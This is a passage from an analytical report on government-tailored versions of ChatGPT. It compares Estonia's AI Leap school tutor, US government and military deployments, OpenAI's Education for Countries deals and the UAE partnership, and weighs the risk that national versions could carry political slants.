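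| United States, ChatGPT Gov | Officials | Hosting and security | Each agency's own Microsoft cloud | Microsoft | No reported change | Launched in January 2025 |
| United States, GenAI.mil | Military and civilian defence staff | "Custom", with few details | Government-approved cloud | Department of War | No reported change | Announced in February 2026 |
| Germany | Public employees | Hosting | German data centres | SAP | No reported change | Planned for 2026 |
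| Kazakhstan | Teachers | Subscriptions and training | Not stated | The government | No reported change | Running |
| Jordan | Students and teachers | A national assistant, Siraj | Not stated | A national technology council | Not stated | Running |
| United Kingdom | Undecided | Nothing yet | Undecided | The government | No reported change | Non-binding memorandum |
| Qatar | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | PwC | Not stated | Partnership signed |

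### Estonia's version for students

In its February post, OpenAI named only Estonia as piloting a localized ChatGPT. The app is part of AI Leap, a national programme for using AI in schools. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, often just to get a quick answer, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The government decided a ban would not work and set out to offer something better for learning.

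The Estonian app responds to a student's request for an essay about Greek gods by asking what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. AI Leap's app gives brief answers in Estonian and switches to another language only when a student is learning one. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes and asking them to explain their reasoning. The developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it doesn't meet them.

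The education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI built the app on ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for schools and universities, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. AI Leap has its own development team, which refines the system instructions in response to feedback. This suggests that written instructions determine much of the app's behaviour. If so, the Estonians can change that behaviour without retraining the model, and should be able to move the app to a newer model fairly easily.

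Some of the changes are purely practical. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, told GovInsider that students treat AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal problems. Telling a distressed teenager to call 911 doesn't help in Estonia, where the emergency number is 112. The app can recognize warning signs in a conversation and direct the student to Estonian support services.

Estonia also strictly limits who can use the conversations. Under a recent law, a student's chats count as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without the student's consent. The Innovator reports that OpenAI and Google had to sign data agreements with the government. The agreements prohibit them from training their models on student data and require them to store it in agreed data centres. Such terms would be at least as valuable in the UAE, where people have more reason to worry about who reads their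 questions.

The published accounts don't suggest that Estonia has asked for a political line. But OpenAI says the Estonian pilot incorporates local curricula, and a curriculum always contains some politics. Estonian schools teach, for example, that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which Russia's government disputes. The historical evidence supports the Estonian account, so an app that follows it is still accurate. An app that followed a less honest curriculum would be slanted even if nobody had asked for propaganda. OpenAI's promise of objectivity might not prevent this, because the promise covers products offered directly to consumers, and schools get ChatGPT Edu as organizations.

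In Estonia, concerns about political influence focus on the supplier. A risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists 12 risks, including "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company might convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The ethicists also warn that the supplier could raise its prices, but they note that a home-built app might be less capable and less secure than a foreign service.

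The assessment is a useful precedent because the programme paid outside experts to list the risks, then published a summary. The experts were not fully independent, since AI Leap was their client, but they raised awkward subjects, including whether the app could threaten the Estonian language. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), a press release in the Estonian teachers' newspaper, says AI Leap is working with the Institute of the Estonian Language to assess how well the models fit the country's language and culture.

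### Uptake and results in Estonia

Students were originally due to get access on 1 September 2025, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the EU's network on education policy. They got the app in late January 2026. Apolitical explains that schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until an amendment in December 2025. In the meantime, about 900 students tried the app and generally liked being asked questions.

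Published figures for the use of ChatGPT Edu in Estonia measure different things. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "now reaches over 20,000 students", but the whole pilot covered about 20,000, so this figure probably counts everyone with access. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of them used the app weekly, fewer than one in five of those eligible. In May, the education minister said that about half of the 20,000 were using it, according to Fintech in Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026). Uptake was therefore growing, but students who dislike the app's questions can still get a finished essay from ordinary ChatGPT.

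Schools also differed greatly. *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) draws on interviews that a participant in AI Leap's student programme held with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April. In some schools, people did not know how to create an account. Five schools are a small sample of the 154 in the pilot, but the finding fits the low number of accounts in March.

Nobody yet knows whether the app helps students learn. The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardized tests and students' chat logs. The trial also tracks changes in motivation and persistence. Apolitical expected findings in 2026, but the researchers do not appear to have published any by early December. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* says the company developed the measurement method with the two universities. OpenAI is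 therefore helping to evaluate its own product, although it has promised to publish the findings.

Estonia has expanded the programme without waiting for them. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that vocational schools joined in autumn 2026 and basic schools began training their teachers, although basic-school pupils cannot yet use the app. The original plan was to add 38,000 students in the programme's second year.

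Estonia therefore has a localized ChatGPT that is definitely running, while the UAE's government version may not be. But the two projects have little in common beyond the supplier. Estonia changed how the model teaches and has published much of what it asked for.

### American government versions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov for American agencies in January 2025. Each agency can run it in its own Microsoft cloud, which makes it easier to meet government security rules, but it does not change the model's answers. *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* lists many of the same features as OpenAI's business product, with the then-standard GPT-4o model and the usual usage policies.

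The military version may go further. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published three days after the Semafor story, announced a "custom version" of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, an AI platform used by 3 million military and civilian personnel. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, approved it for unclassified work such as summarizing policies and drafting contracts. Data stays within the government's systems, and OpenAI does not use it to train its public models.

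OpenAI does not explain whether the military model's answers differ from ordinary ChatGPT's. It says the safeguards support "all lawful uses", which could mean that the model answers lawful military questions that ordinary ChatGPT would refuse. OpenAI's red-line principles should still rule out mass surveillance, even if a government considered a particular programme lawful.

In one respect, this is closer to the UAE arrangement than Estonia's app is, because a government has its own version while the public uses another. But OpenAI describes a tool for staff, with no local speech restrictions or official political line. The American government does set a political condition for the language models it buys, since Trump's 2025 order requires them to be ideologically neutral. Officials could use such a condition to push for answers they prefer, although outsiders can at least hold them to the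 standard of neutrality.

### Subscriptions, data centres and memoranda

OpenAI launched Education for Countries in January 2026. The first group included Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Trinidad and Tobago, the UAE and an association of Italian universities. Singapore joined in May. OpenAI promises all of them "localized AI tools for learning", but most of the results it has published are about training and use.

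In Kazakhstan, over 84,000 educators completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. But OpenAI mentions no Kazakh curriculum or local rules of behaviour, so this looks like a large subscription deal. For Greece, OpenAI's May update reports only a start-up programme, which chose 21 companies from 240 applicants. Singapore's education ministry is building tools with OpenAI's help, including one to help students practise their mother tongues.

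OpenAI says more than a million students and 100,000 teachers in Jordan have "engaged" an assistant called Siraj, part of an initiative led by the country's National Council for Future Technology. One brief visit might count as engagement, so the figure is weak evidence of regular use. Still, a state-led assistant for a million young people could have much more influence on public opinion than a drafting tool for officials. OpenAI does not describe how Siraj handles political questions.

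Germany's deal mainly concerns where the models are hosted. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, which is meant to bring OpenAI's models to public employees in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud is to run the service in German data centres with Microsoft technology. The companies emphasized data protection and legal compliance. The arrangement would let German officials use the models without sending files abroad, but it would not tailor the models' answers to Germany.

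South Korea's relationship with OpenAI is also more about infrastructure. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Samsung and SK on chips and data centres, and signed a memorandum with the science ministry. Kakao has put ChatGPT inside its popular messaging app, KakaoTalk, changing how people reach the model. The government has backed Korean companies to build their own models so that the country has AI the state can shape.

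In India, OpenAI has mostly tried to win users and improve the shared model. From November 2025, it offered a free year of its cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go. That month it also released IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, written with local experts. Improving the model on such questions improves it for everyone, including Indians abroad. This kind of localization avoids the main dangers of a national version because it does not require separate answers for each country.

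Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI and U.K. Government Partner to Accelerate AI Innovation* describes the British agreement as a memorandum of non-binding commitments to explore the use of AI by civil servants and to help citizens "navigate public services". The memorandum could lead to a public chatbot, but it does not announce one. Qatar has signed an AI partnership with OpenAI and the consulting firm PwC, according to a headline in Middle East AI News. This establishes a commercial relationship, but not a plan for a Qatari version of ChatGPT.

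### Countries with strict speech laws

A deal for subscriptions could still become more like the UAE arrangement, especially in countries that punish political speech. Kazakhstan makes it a crime to insult the president. In November 2025, the lower house of its parliament voted to ban "propaganda" for same-sex relationships, much like the hypothetical measure in the Semafor report. Jordan's 2023 cybercrime law punishes false news and speech that threatens "societal peace". If OpenAI applied its rule on local law strictly, such measures could affect what ChatGPT tells people in both countries.

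Schools would be a sensitive place to start. A ministry that provides a chatbot to students can plausibly ask for age limits, respect for the curriculum and protection from harmful content, but a broad interpretation of "harmful" could cover an accurate account of a protest. Estonia reduces this risk by publishing descriptions of how its app should teach and protecting students' privacy by law. OpenAI could require similar safeguards from every member of Education for Countries.

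A government can act against a chatbot that it hasn't helped to adapt. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some content from Grok, xAI's chatbot, after it produced insults about President Erdoğan on X. A company facing such orders has a commercial reason to restrict its model in advance. If it did, the country would get the consumer part of the UAE arrangement through legal pressure, without a partnership.

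### Do OpenAI's rivals make similar deals?

The closest known parallel is in Saudi Arabia, another Gulf monarchy. In November 2025, xAI and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre and for the use of Grok across the country. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. As in OpenAI's UAE deal, a state-linked company provides computing power, distributes the American model at home and holds a stake in its developer. The companies did not announce that Grok would follow a Saudi political line.

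xAI also has an education deal on a much larger scale than Estonia's. In December 2025, it agreed with El Salvador to bring a Grok tutor to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools. Governments looking for a national tutor therefore have a choice of suppliers, and a company that insists on strict conditions may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

Google is involved in some of the same projects as OpenAI. Estonian teachers get premium versions of both ChatGPT and Gemini, and Shah (2026) says in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* that Google also worked on the specialized chatbots for students. Gemini was on GenAI.mil before ChatGPT was. Having several suppliers gives the customer more bargaining power and lets users compare answers.

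The French company Mistral offers governments more control because it publishes the weights of many of its models. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to use Mistral's technology on French-controlled infrastructure. Riin Saadjärv, head of education technology at Estonia's education ministry, told The Innovator that Estonia had negotiated with Mistral for its schools programme, but that Mistral's product could not yet do what the programme needed. Saadjärv said Estonia would negotiate with any European supplier whose model met its criteria.

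G42 was already an established route into the UAE before Stargate. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* notes that Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Emirati money is now going the other way, into OpenAI.

National AI deals are common among OpenAI's rivals, and some include a product adapted to local needs. But reported plans to tune a leading American chatbot to a government's political outlook are still rare. Governments and companies have little reason to announce such plans, so others could exist without outsiders knowing.

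### What makes the UAE unusual

The UAE can offer OpenAI far more than most countries can. Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 is building it with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, and Middle East AI News reported that they were still due by the end of the year.

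In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. OpenAI also announced that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", without explaining what would change for people who could already use it. The company said the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Abu Dhabi could therefore host services for other governments as well as its own.

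Estonia's pilot is much smaller, with a first-year budget of €4 million, half of it from private partners. That comes to about €160 for each of the roughly 24,900 students and teachers, including training and research. Estonia signed its agreement in February 2025, before OpenAI for Countries began asking partners to invest in Stargate, and its published budget includes no such investment. A small country can evidently get a localized product without paying for data centres.

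The UAE's position is even more unusual because MGX, the investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, has repeatedly invested in OpenAI. MGX joined OpenAI and SoftBank at the announcement of the American Stargate project in January 2025. That October, it bought OpenAI shares from existing holders in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion, according to Albergotti. It later co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, which MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Doubles Down on AI* describes as its fifth follow-on investment in the company.

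Buying shares doesn't entitle MGX to decide what ChatGPT says about the UAE, and there is no public evidence that it has tried. But OpenAI needs enormous sums for computing and may want money from the same investors again. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI would therefore find it harder to refuse a request from the UAE than a similar one from a country that buys only subscriptions.

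G42's role also concentrates influence. The company is a partner in Stargate UAE, in the reported government version and in ADNOC's deal. *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) reports that the deal makes ADNOC the first company in its sector to adopt Frontier. G42's subsidiary Inception42 holds the five-year agreement signed in November. OpenAI has other partners in the UAE, including EMB Global, an Abu Dhabi company that builds AI systems for governments and businesses and joined OpenAI's partner network in 2026. But EMB Global does not appear to have anything like G42's combination of computing, government business and ties to the ruling family.

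Estonia spreads these roles more widely. A foundation runs the programme, companies provide half the money, university researchers help design the app, and OpenAI and Google supply models. If the education minister wanted the app to praise the government, several organizations would have to cooperate or fail to notice.

### Why other governments may get their own versions

Cost is unlikely to stop other countries. Fine-tuning needs relatively little computing, and Estonia's experience suggests that instructions can accomplish a lot without fine-tuning. Local firms may also do some of the work. OpenAI has committed $150 million to its partner network and aims to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of 2026, according to Middle East AI News. A consultancy in Doha or Astana could write a ministry's instructions and assemble its documents, while OpenAI supplied only the model.

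Demand is also strong. OpenAI said in May that it was choosing the next group for Education for Countries. Other governments have noticed the Estonian version in particular. An Irish parliamentary committee heard evidence about it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Elected politicians can easily defend a tutor that makes students think, so it is likely to spread faster than a chatbot that follows a government's official line.

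Tuning a chatbot may bring in modest revenue, but a national version can help OpenAI win larger contracts. Once officials have used ChatGPT for routine work, OpenAI can offer agents, engineers and computing to the rest of the state. The UAE is the clearest example, although nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the tuned version helped secure the agreements of November 2026.

### What could stop the arrangement from spreading

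The bad press that Albergotti expects would deter OpenAI most when a version has an obvious political purpose. One convincing example of ChatGPT producing state propaganda could make customers elsewhere doubt the ordinary product. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse some requests, but also to keep quiet about them.

Maintenance is a less visible obstacle. If OpenAI had tuned versions for ten countries, released four new models a year and tested each version in two languages, it would need 80 rounds of testing a year, and more if local laws changed. Someone would also have to check for the unintended political shifts that fine-tuning can cause. Small countries might wait months for an update or receive only a set of instructions for the shared model. Instructions are easier to maintain than a tuned version, but they still need retesting when the model changes.

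American policy encourages companies to sell AI to allies. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to support packages that combine chips, models and applications. OpenAI says it developed Stargate UAE in close coordination with the US government. Washington can use export controls to decide which countries get advanced chips. A government it distrusts may therefore have to use a model hosted elsewhere, but there is no equivalent barrier for a friendly government with a poor record on free speech.

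The Trump administration has strongly objected to some foreign speech rules, but mainly to protect Americans. In May 2025, the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor speech in the United States, and in December it barred five Europeans, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. In August 2025, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might break US consumer law. He was particularly concerned that companies would apply one country's restrictions worldwide because that was simpler.

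Localization answers that concern because a filter that works only in the UAE does not affect American users. The same policy could therefore push OpenAI towards more national restrictions on ChatGPT, as the legally safest way to operate in countries that demand them. It would limit the UAE arrangement only if Washington began to object to American companies censoring foreigners in their own countries, which these measures do not address.
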